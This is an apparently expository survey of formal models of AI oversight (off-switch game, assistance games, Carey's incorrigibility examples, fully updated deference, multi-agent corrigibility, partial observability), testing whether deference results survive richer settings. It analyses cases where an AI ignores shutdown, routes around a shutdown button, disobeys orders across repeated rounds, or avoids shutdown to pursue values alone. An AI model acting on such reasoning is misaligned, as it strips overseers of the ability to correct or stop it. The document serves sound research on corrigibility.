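# Which Results from Simplified Formal Models of AI Oversight Held Up in Richer Settings

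## Simplified models of oversight and what they leave out

AI oversight is how people check, correct or stop what an AI system does, for example by approving an action before it happens, switching the system off, rating its answers or judging its arguments. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied oversight with mathematical models borrowed from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A typical model has one human, one AI and one decision, and it omits enough of real life that a researcher can prove what an ideal AI would do. The proofs are sound, but they may not be a good guide to AI systems that work for days alongside people who make mistakes and see only part of what is going on. Later researchers have checked whether several of the best-known results still hold under more realistic conditions.

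### What a formal model contains

To write down a model of oversight, a theorist has to settle who the players are, what each of them knows, what each can do, what every outcome is worth, and what counts as playing well. A small example shows all of this. An assistant program offers to delete old files for a user by running a script. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, the script suits one version or the other, and all four combinations are equally likely. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give these payoffs for running the script:

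| User's system | Script written for 1.0 | Script written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the script fails harmlessly) | +5 |

The assistant can run the script, drop it, or wait for the user to approve or refuse it. Not running the script has a payoff of 0. Suppose for now that the user sees both the system version and the script, while the assistant sees neither.

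A policy is a rule that fixes what a player does in each situation, and an optimal policy pair is the combination of one policy per player with the highest expected payoff. Running the script at once pays (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 0.5 on average. If the assistant waits, a sensible user approves only the two good combinations, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so the assistant should wait. Choosing to wait for the human when acting alone is possible is called deference. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved a general version of this result for a rational human.

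Waiting is valuable only because the user's decision is linked to what is good for her. If she approved by tossing a coin, waiting would have an expected value of half of 0.5, which is worse than running the script straight away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that an AI that regards the human as random noise never strictly gains by waiting.

### One example in five models

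The file request as described is a one-shot game. The players meet once, with no later round to learn from or plan for.

In the next model, a new request arrives every morning, with a different folder and a different script. The assistant looks at the request, acts, and collects a reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out this protocol for a contextual bandit. (The "context" is the request. "Bandit" comes from slot machines, whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing.) The assistant can learn from repetition, so after a month it has a fair idea of which scripts tend to cause trouble, but today's choice has no effect on which request comes tomorrow. In its standard form, this model has one decision-maker, as do the next two, so the user is just part of the assistant's surroundings.

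In a Markov decision process, or MDP, actions change the situation that comes next, as when a deleted file stays deleted. The theorist specifies the possible states of the disk, the available actions, the reward for each action in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with the reward t days ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. Suppose that deleting a folder of logs earns a reward of +3 today for freeing space, but brings a penalty of 0.5 on every later day because the user misses the logs. With γ = 0.9, the later penalties add up to 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, so the deletion is worth −1.5 overall. A bandit model counts only today's reward, so in that model the deletion is worth +3.

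An agent in an MDP sees the whole state. If the assistant cannot tell which version the computer runs, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The assistant must then keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and update it as evidence comes in. It starts with a probability of 50 percent for version 2.0. If it runs a script written for 1.0 and the script fails harmlessly, this probability rises to 100 percent, because that outcome occurs only on version 2.0. Some actions, such as reading a system file, become worth taking purely for what they reveal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a contextual bandit is a special case of a POMDP in which the next state depends on neither the action nor the previous state.

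The last step makes the user a player again, with her preferences as the hidden fact. In an assistance game, a human and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition, and these games are also commonly called CIRL, after its title. At the start, a random draw sets a parameter θ, which might represent how much the user cares about old photographs compared with free space. She observes θ, while the assistant knows only the probability distribution it was drawn from. At every step after that, both see the state of the disk, act, and receive a reward that depends on θ.

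The user now has a reason to teach the assistant. She might delete one file by hand, slowly, to show it what sort of file she wants gone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who acts as though the AI were absent is not, in general, following the best joint policy. They also proved that a CIRL game reduces to a POMDP in which each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ. With a thousand disk states and twenty possible sets of preferences, the POMDP has 20,000 hidden states, which makes it a large problem but a familiar kind.

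### The simplifications that recur

Most theorems about oversight rest on some selection from the following nine assumptions.

- Play lasts one round. The theorist can then write the best policy as a formula, since no later state, belief or chance of correction hangs on today's choice. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, removed state changes for much the same reason and obtained exact results for a single round. The version with changing states is still open.
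- Both players observe the full state. The human's preferences are then the only secret, which is what makes the reduction from CIRL to a POMDP work. When each side sees different fragments, finding the best policy pair belongs to a much harder class of problems, for which general algorithms need time that grows doubly exponentially.
- The human is rational. A refusal then proves that the action was bad. Many theorists soften this to a noisily rational human (the Boltzmann model), who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. Real people can be a long way from either. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained two simulated humans to maximise reward at building houses in the video game Minecraft. After five minutes these had finished 96 and 97 percent of the house; actual people had finished 42 percent.
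- Feedback is free. Waiting and getting approval then pays exactly what acting at once would have paid, so the theorist can compare the two on information alone. In the file example waiting is ahead by 1.5, and an interruption that costs the user more than that reverses the answer.
- The AI starts with a correct prior, meaning that its initial probabilities match the real ones. One distribution can then serve for both the world and the AI's beliefs about it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by the researcher Ryan Carey that an agent with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can fail to be corrigible, that is, can fail to let people correct it or shut it down, inside the very framework meant to secure this.
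- The players share one payoff. There is then a single number to maximise and no conflict of interest to analyse. This assumption carries a great deal of weight. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and building such an AI is itself an unsolved problem.
- The rules of the game are common knowledge: each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Each can then work out what the other's move means. A user who knows that the assistant asks only about risky scripts can read the question itself as a warning.
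- There is one AI. The theorist has one incentive to calculate, and can ignore the possibility that a second agent runs the script that the first one held back.
- Everyone plays optimally. It is then enough to describe the best policy pair, without explaining how anybody would find it.

The last of these leaves out a practical difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in the CIRL paper that computing an optimal pair of policies is different from solving the game in practice, where the human and the assistant cannot settle everything in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the two learn instead. Ten possible preferences, five human actions and four assistant actions already allow ten billion joint policies (5¹⁰ × 4⁵). The paper proves that no efficient pair of learning algorithms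 can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best joint policy would achieve in the long run, unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are equal. This is a worst-case limit, and learning may do much better in particular games.

Researchers have mostly relaxed these assumptions one or two at a time. Garber and colleagues, for instance, dropped full observation but kept the single round, the free feedback and the rational human. So there is usually decent evidence about what happens when one assumption fails, but much less about what happens when four fail at once, as they do in real deployments.

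### Theorem and lesson

A theorem holds under stated assumptions, but people tend to remember a shorter version that omits some of them, such as "an AI that is unsure what we want will let us switch it off." We call this shorter version the lesson. Drawing a lesson is legitimate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so openly in the off-switch paper, where they described a model kept "as simple as possible" and said they expected its qualitative results to generalise. But the lesson is a prediction about settings that the proof does not cover, and it can be wrong there.

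A richer setting is a more general model, a simulation or an experiment that puts back something the simplified model left out. A lesson from the simplified model is confirmed if it holds in the richer setting, qualified if it holds only under added conditions, and overturned if it fails.

The log folder example shows how a theorem can remain true while the lesson drawn from it fails in another setting. In a contextual bandit with known rewards, taking the action with the highest immediate reward every day is optimal because nothing done today affects tomorrow. That premise is false in the MDP, where an assistant that follows the same rule deletes the logs for an immediate gain of 3 but ends with a total of −1.5.

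*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proved that when a human and an AI each see only part of the state, the best assistant must sometimes take an action that blocks what the human can see. The classic theorem that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off still holds, but it covers only one person deciding alone, so it doesn't support the natural inference that a helpful assistant would never block its user's view. Emmons and colleagues also recovered a version of the theorem for two players by judging the assistant's whole policy rather than its separate actions.

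Deciding whether a lesson was qualified or overturned takes some judgement. Almost any failed lesson can be rescued by adding enough conditions, so it matters whether a real deployment might meet them. For example, the condition that the human knows everything the AI knows is easy to state but hard to meet when a capable AI has its own sensors and has just read a codebase. A verdict also applies only to a particular setting, since the same lesson can hold over repeated rounds and fail when information is hidden.

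### Three routes out of a simplified model

Researchers have used three methods to test whether a result from a simplified model holds in richer settings, and *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses all three. In its model, the AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee.

One way to check a simplified result in a richer setting is to prove a more general theorem. Overman and Bayati extended the one-shot decision about an off switch to a game with many steps and changing states, and proved results for that game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly extends an adapted form of Garber and colleagues' one-step game to many steps. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test, and when the old model is a special case of the new one, comparing them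 shows which assumption the original result depended on. But theorists relax only the assumptions that the mathematics lets them relax. Tong's model gives the human and the AI private information, which Overman and Bayati's lacks, but omits their changing states. Neither model contains the other, so a claim that one is richer has to specify in what respect.

A simulation can drop assumptions that the proofs need, especially optimal play. Overman and Bayati simulated an AI that had learned its route across a 10-by-12 grid before patches of lava appeared in its way. A simulated human could spot danger but did not know the way to the goal. The AI learned by trial and error when to ask, and the human learned separately, in the same way, when to oversee. They ended with a joint policy that never entered the lava. This is evidence that ordinary learners can find the kind of behaviour the theorems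 describe, at least on this grid. The main simulation gave both players the same reward, so it provides no evidence about conflicting interests.

Experiments on trained models or on people depart furthest from the formal models. Overman and Bayati built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services, trained language models with about 30 billion parameters on 114 of them, and kept the other 30 for testing. A language model also played the human overseer, and tests with real overseers remain to be done. Laidlaw and colleagues recruited people to build the same Minecraft house alone, with AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. Such experiments include errors and habits that the formal models leave out, but their results are also the hardest to interpret. When a lesson fails with real people or trained networks, any of the nine assumptions might be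 the cause, and when it holds, the system may be behaving well for reasons that have little to do with the theorem.

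## The off-switch game with less ideal humans, repeated rounds and several agents

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has one round, one AI, a human who never errs, and no penalty for asking the human questions. How well its result about uncertainty and deference holds up depends greatly on which of these conditions changes.

### The game and its theorem

An AI is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can act without consulting her, for a payoff of U, switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it (payoff U) or press the off switch (payoff 0). Both players receive the same payoff.

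Let p(U) be the chance that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting has an expected value of E[p(U)U], where E stands for the average over the AI's beliefs. An AI that doesn't wait takes the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and blocks it otherwise, so waiting yields max(U, 0), which is never less than U or 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least max(E[U], 0), and Δ cannot be negative. If the AI assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive. Waiting then beats acting by the expected harm that the human's refusals prevent, and it beats switching off by the expected benefit of the actions she approves.

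For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. On average, acting is worth 7 − 3 = 4 and waiting is worth 7, because the human blocks the bad case, so Δ is 7 − 4 = 3.

The theorem holds for any belief, however confident. An AI that is 99 percent sure the action is good still prefers to wait, but the expected payoff is only 9.9 for waiting and 9.8 for acting. Because the difference is so small, a slight departure from the ideal conditions can reverse the choice.

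### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10, or 7 − 10e. Acting is still worth 4, so waiting is better only when e is below 0.3. The AI's best guess is wrong 30 percent of the time, and because a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the AI should wait only for a human who is wrong less often than that. An AI that was 97 percent sure would therefore act without waiting for a human who errs 5 percent of the time (9.4 for acting, 9.2 for waiting).

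*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. The calculation requires only five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's reliability in each case.

When the AI's best guess is to go ahead, only wrongful refusals give it a reason to bypass the human. A careless overseer who approves every good action but also lets bad ones through at rate m offers little protection. Waiting for her is still worth 7 − 3m, which never falls below 4, the value of acting without asking her. If an overcautious overseer catches every bad action but refuses good ones at rate f, waiting is worth 7(1 − f), which falls below 4 once f passes 3/7, or about 43 percent.

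Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the human as noisily rational, which is less crude than a fixed error rate because her errors become rarer as the stakes rise. She lets the AI act with probability p(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin toss. They gave the AI a Gaussian (bell-curve) belief about U, with mean μ and variance σ², and found that it may rightly decline to wait for her decision if it is confident and she is unreliable. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

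Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary. The AI waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

By symmetry, the proof needs to cover only μ ≥ 0, where the alternative to waiting is to act. Waiting changes the outcome only when the human refuses, so Δ is the average of −U/(exp(U/β) + 1). The factor 1/(exp(U/β) + 1) equals exp(−U/2β)/(exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)). Multiplying a Gaussian by exp(−U/2β) gives, up to a positive constant, the same Gaussian moved left by σ²/(2β). So Δ is a negative constant times the average of U/(exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)) over the shifted Gaussian. This function takes opposite values at U and −U, so its average is zero when the shifted Gaussian is centred on zero, which happens at μ = σ²/(2β). For a larger μ the average is positive and Δ is negative, so the AI acts.

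The two-outcome example has mean 4 and variance 84. An AI with a Gaussian belief of the same mean and variance waits as long as β is at most 10.5. At that value, the human misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 28 percent of the time, close to the 30 percent found above. The limit on β is proportional to the variance, so if the AI halves its standard deviation by learning more, the limit falls to a quarter.

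A designer might respond by keeping the AI less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the human gets the most value from the game when the AI's uncertainty matches the evidence. Additional uncertainty strengthens the AI's incentive to wait but lowers the value to the human, because the AI becomes worse at choosing which action to propose. The value falls more steeply when the AI has more actions to choose from.

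In all these models the AI's beliefs are simply given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added the step in which the AI forms them. A signalling game is one in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, who then acts. Here the message is a list of comparisons, such as a cook's preferences between risottos with different amounts of butter. The AI estimates the cook's tastes from the list and then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one, or ask. Random error can affect both her comparisons and her final decision. The result has four cases:

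| | AI certain of her tastes | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Waiting is never worse than the alternatives | Waiting is always optimal |
| Error-prone human | Waiting is never optimal | Depends on how the uncertainty compares with the error |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only a single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, but this adds little evidence because the table already implies it. Three ways of approximating the uncertainty, from crude to careful, led to similar decisions. This result is more informative because it suggests that an AI doesn't need to represent its uncertainty perfectly to defer about as often as it should, at least in a problem this small.

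When the human can make errors, uncertainty about her preferences is still necessary for the AI to defer to her, but it is no longer sufficient. The AI must also be uncertain enough relative to her error rate.

How the AI learns about her can distort that comparison. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who must choose between two answers they cannot compare, as raters of language models often must. Such a person may choose differently on different days, which looks like error to the AI and weakens its reason to defer to her. Letting raters answer that they cannot choose would avoid the problem. The paper also proposes giving shutdown instructions strict priority over every other goal. This would be a different kind of safeguard, because the AI would obey whether or not it was uncertain.

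### When the AI has the wrong reward model

The theorem still holds when the AI's probabilities are inaccurate, provided the AI assigns some probability to the action being harmful and trusts the human's judgement. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines an AI that mistakenly assigns zero probability to the truth.

In Carey's games the AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The gamble is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and can recommend an action, but the AI decides. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI calculates the gamble's value as 2 + 52θ. This faulty AI calculates that the gamble pays either 2 or 54, both more than the safe option, so it gambles whatever the human recommends. In 5 percent of all cases the AI is faulty and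 θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases lower her expected payoff by 2.5, which is enough to make it negative.

Carey then added a shutdown button, which the human can use after the AI has chosen the gamble but before the gamble pays out, and tried several ways of making the AI respect it:

| Version of the game | Response of the faulty AI | Best expected payoff for the human |
|---|---|---|
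| Button, AI decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| AI hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but a detour avoids the button | Takes the detour | Negative |
| Detour, plus a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the correct AI | 0 |
| Detour costs 0.01, shutdown pays what the AI would otherwise have earned | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Same, but the detour earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative |

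The first row contradicts the lesson. The AI is uncertain about θ and is trying to serve the human, yet it ignores her order to shut down. Its uncertainty doesn't help, because under its faulty reward model shutting down is a mistake for both values of θ. It also assumes that she errs up to 1 percent of the time, so it can treat the order as an error. The AI is therefore certain that it shouldn't shut down, and an AI with that certainty never gains by waiting for a human who can err.

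The last two rows differ only in whether avoiding the button lowers or raises the AI's payoff by a trivial amount. Both are plausible in practice, since an AI might find another use for the hardware that runs the button.

Carey chose these numbers to make the failure visible, so they aren't evidence of how often real systems would contain such an error. Any mistake that leaves the AI sure of something false about the human's interests, not just a flipped sign, could have the same effect, and checking the AI's predictions may not reveal it. One earlier proposal had the AI follow orders for a trial period and take over only if its model had predicted the orders well. If the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the AI sees the human order this one action every time, predicts every order correctly, takes over, and performs the bad version from then on.

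The lesson does not hold as protection against serious design errors. Carey argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. As the table shows, hard-coding obedience is not enough, because the AI must also have no reason to avoid or dismantle the module.

### Repeated rounds and costly questions

Suppose next that the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions. Action *a* is worth −1 to the human each time, and action *b* is worth +1. In the first round the AI proposes *a*, and she tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that *a* is bad. In a one-round game it would now switch off, because it would have no better option. But with 99 rounds left, *b* might be worth as much as 99 in total, so the AI serves her better by disobeying the order, skipping the rest of this round and proposing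 *b* in the next.

This happens partly because the human has too few possible replies. If she can say only "go ahead" or "shut down", the AI cannot tell whether she objects to one action or wants it to stop altogether. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this by letting her reject the proposed action while keeping the AI on. A rational human who would like *b* now says "wait" when the AI proposes *a*. An order to shut down then implies that nothing the AI could offer is worth having, so it has no reason to continue.

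The repair depends on the human using the replies correctly. If she sometimes says "shut down" by mistake, the AI has to weigh that possibility against everything it might still achieve. When more rounds remain, a smaller chance of a mistake is enough to justify asking again. People also find it harder to judge a long plan than a single action, so her errors may become more common when they matter more. She could approve one small step at a time instead, but then she would have to answer many more questions.

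In a single round, as in the file example, the AI stops asking once the utility lost by asking exceeds the advantage of waiting, which is 3 in the +10 or −10 case. Benavoli and colleagues showed that an AI that is certain of the human's preferences never defers if communicating loses any utility, however little, even if the human is rational.

Repetition can make the first question more valuable and the later ones worthless. Suppose the same action, with the same unknown U, is available in all 100 rounds, and each question reduces the AI's payoff by 5. An AI playing a single round wouldn't ask. An AI playing 100 rounds should ask only once, in the first round, because the answer applies to every round. Its expected total is then 100 × 7 − 5 = 695, compared with 400 for acting without asking. Most people would probably prefer a household robot that behaves this way to one that asks permission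 before picking up each mug.

Whether the lesson fails here depends on what counts as deference. In the original game, "act at once" covers both acting without asking and disabling the off switch. Once asking carries a penalty, the two must be distinguished, since an AI may act without asking and still stop when told to. The lesson that an uncertain AI leaves its off switch alone can still hold, but the stronger claim that it gives people a chance to object before every action does not. With repeated rounds and only two replies, obedience itself fails, although the AI still refrains from the action that the human rejected.

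### When the AI has nothing left to learn

An AI that asks once and never again is a mild case of a more general problem. In the off-switch game, the AI defers because it can learn from the human, but learning reduces its reason to defer. Once it knows U, it gains nothing by deferring to a rational human and does worse by deferring to an error-prone one. Uncertainty that the AI can never reduce gives it no reason to defer either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent in an MDP that can learn nothing more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function.

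They also acknowledge that their model is limited because the human's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information about U. If the AI had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, develops this possibility into an objection. An AI starts out believing that one of three utility functions correctly describes what is valuable. It pursues the first, sees its programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that the first must be wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose that a compromise between those two would score 40 under either one, and that the programmers, left to themselves, would achieve 60 under whichever is correct. Shutting down looks better than compromising. But the AI may also be able to avoid shutdown,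 study the programmers until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one. If it is more capable than they are, it might score 100.

On this argument, the AI already has a reason to avoid shutdown if it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to do better alone. Making the correct function impossible to learn wouldn't help. The AI defers only because it believes the programmers' behaviour is connected to the correct function, and any such connection would let it learn the function by watching them.

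The main reply is that an AI which has learned the human's preferences correctly is harmless. If her true preferences are among the possibilities it considers, and it interprets the evidence properly, it eventually learns what she wants. It would then resist shutdown only when shutting down would be a mistake by her own standards, so she loses nothing by the measure used in the off-switch game.

The two sides debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, argued that the AI would still let people switch it off, for the reasons given in that paper. He also argued that specifying how an AI should learn human values is real progress, just as writing a correct square-root algorithm is better than guessing the root of one enormous number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research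 Institute, agreed that a good learning rule would probably be far simpler than a full list of human values. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI does best by extracting what information it can from people and then pursuing those values, which gives it no reason to let people shut it down.

Much of the disagreement is about what the off switch is for. Arbital itself grants that a learning rule certain to arrive at the right values would leave little need for corrigibility. People want a switch mainly in case the rule is wrong, and in that case the AI's growing confidence is not reassuring. As in Carey's problem, more evidence doesn't correct an AI that interprets evidence wrongly. The objection therefore shows that uncertainty cannot permanently replace a working switch. It has less force for a system that still has a lot to learn from people and cannot easily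 evade them while it does, so the lesson holds for such a system, but only for a time.

### Several agents

With more than one AI, each has to consider what the others will do. Researchers usually analyse this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Agrawal and colleagues model a group of AI agents overseen by one noisily rational human. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when the other agents are switched off. They call a group corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would strictly prefer acting or switching off to waiting.

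If the effects of the agents' actions add up, a group of individually corrigible agents is always corrigible. Suppose that two agents' actions are worth x and y alone and x + y together. When both agents wait, the human chooses among four combinations worth x + y, x, y and 0. A noisily rational human picks each with a probability proportional to exp(value/β), and exp((x + y)/β) equals exp(x/β) times exp(y/β). Her choice therefore splits into two independent decisions, one about each action. The second agent contributes the same value whether the first acts, waits or switches off, so this contribution doesn't affect the first agent's choice. The argument extends to any number of agents.

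When the effects don't add up, the guarantee can fail. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager with β = 1 can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and the combined value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 alone and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a variance of 1 in both cases. These are the payoffs they expect, with the first agent's listed first:

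| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent were off, each agent would wait, since waiting has an expected payoff of 0.49 and launching its campaign has 0.48. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, because the manager might otherwise run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 believes is bad. Agent 2's best response is then to launch too, which gives it 0.10 instead of the 0.03 it would get by waiting. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, and each agent's expected payoff is lower there than if both had waited.

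The Gaussian threshold explains why. If agent 2 is certain to act, agent 1's decision depends on how much its own campaign would change the result. That change, 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values, has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. With β = 1, agent 1 would wait only if the mean were at most half the variance, or 0.16.

This kind of failure also requires a fallible human. A perfectly rational manager picks the best combination available to her, and an agent that waits only adds to her choices. This is true for every possible set of values, so waiting is still never worse than the alternatives when an agent averages over its beliefs. The lesson therefore holds for several agents with a rational human. With a fallible human, it also requires the agents' combined effect to equal the sum of their separate effects. This is a demanding condition, and two campaigns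 competing for the same customers or the same budget don't meet it.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even small departures from it can break a guarantee that covers every individually corrigible agent. Many of these agents can still tolerate a small departure. Suppose that acting together adds a fixed bonus c to the sum of the two values, with β and the variance both equal to 1. If the other agent acts, an agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 stops waiting once c exceeds 0.1, while one that expects 0.2 waits until c exceeds 0.3. The agents in the advertising example expect 0.48 before any bonus, which is very close to the limit of 0.5.

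In an earlier two-agent model, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found conditions under which both agents ask for supervision. But when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases one of them asked for supervision more often as the human became less rational, whereas in the single-agent game a less reliable human only weakens the agent's reason to wait.

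The advertising example also depends on the agents not talking to each other. Each knows that the other holds the opposite view of both campaigns, but neither treats this as evidence or asks what the other has seen. Agrawal and colleagues leave communication and learning between agents to future work. Pooling their evidence might remove the disagreement that drives the agents to act.

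## The off-switch game when human and AI know different things

The humans in the previous section may make mistakes, but they know every fact about the action that the AI knows. Real users often know less about an action than the assistant does. For example, a coding assistant has read the script it proposes to run, while the user may have seen only a one-line description.

Garber and colleagues added private knowledge to the off-switch game. Chance first selects a state S, which covers every relevant fact, including the human's preferences. The human and the AI then each receive a private observation that depends on S. They have the same moves as in the original game, and both receive a payoff of u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. The human is rational and the other assumptions of the original game are unchanged, so any difference in the result must come from the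 human and the AI having different information.

### A rational user whom the assistant should sometimes bypass

In the first version of the file example, the user saw both her system version and the script, and waiting earned 2 on average. Now she sees only the version, and the assistant sees only which version the script suits. The table compares two policies for the assistant, each with the user's best response:

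| User's system | Script written for | Payoff if it runs | Assistant always waits | Assistant runs 1.0 scripts at once, otherwise waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | +3 | 0 (she refuses) | +3 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −5 | 0 (she refuses) | 0 (she refuses) |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a user on version 1.0 faces a script that is as likely to be worth −5 as +3, so she refuses every script, including the good ones. They do better if the assistant runs scripts written for 1.0 without asking, since these gain 3 on one system and lose only 1 on the other, and asks only about scripts that might crash the computer. This averages 1.75, more than any other pair of policies. Even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what she wants, the best joint policy sometimes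 has the assistant act without asking her.

### When deference is still optimal

Part of the original result still holds. Garber and colleagues call the AI's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the human's observation provides. They prove that in that case there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits, and that if the human's observation is redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits.

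The proof for the first case has two steps. In the first, the AI sees exactly what the human sees. The human can then achieve alone whatever the two could achieve together, by allowing the action only when it would have gone ahead anyway, so nothing is lost if the AI always waits. The second step adds noise to the AI's observation. The best possible payoff cannot rise, because the players have less information. The payoff from always waiting stays the same, because that strategy never used the AI's observation, so always waiting is still optimal.

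The file example shows both cases. If the user can also read the script, the assistant can always defer to the user, and the average payoff is 2. If the assistant can also read the system version, it can run the right scripts without ever deferring, and the average payoff is again 2.

The original theorem is the special case of the first result in which the human knows the action's value U and the AI has no observation of its own. Garber and colleagues call this ignorance one-sided. The new theorem doesn't require the human to know U. A user who has no idea whether a backup exists can still have the final say, provided the assistant has no idea either. So the original result required the human to be rational and the AI to know nothing relevant that she didn't, but it didn't require her to know everything about the situation.

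The lesson therefore holds only under an added condition, which is hard to meet because people nearly always have private information about their preferences and a useful AI nearly always has private information about its work. The AIs that people most want to be able to switch off are also likely to have the most private information. In Tong's game, too, both sides have private information, the human about her preferences and the AI about how good its proposals are.

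### Why better information can reduce deference

Informing the human better, restricting what the AI sees, or letting the two talk can each make the AI defer less, even though these seem like obvious remedies when the AI bypasses the human because each knows something different.

The first case involves a better-informed human. The user now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the script is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

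| User's system | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, the four possible payoffs average −0.75 and she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The assistant does best by waiting with both types of script, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

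When she sees the full number, she also approves on version 1.1, where the average is +0.5. Waiting with script B now gives the best possible result, because she refuses only where running it would lose 5. With script A, however, she answers wrongly on both older versions, refusing a gain of 1 and approving a loss of 2. The assistant does better to run script A at once, which yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 over the three versions, while waiting yields −2 + 3 = 1. The average payoff rises to 8/6, and the assistant now asks only about script B. If it always had to ask, the average would be 7/6, so the user would still gain from seeing the full number, but by less.

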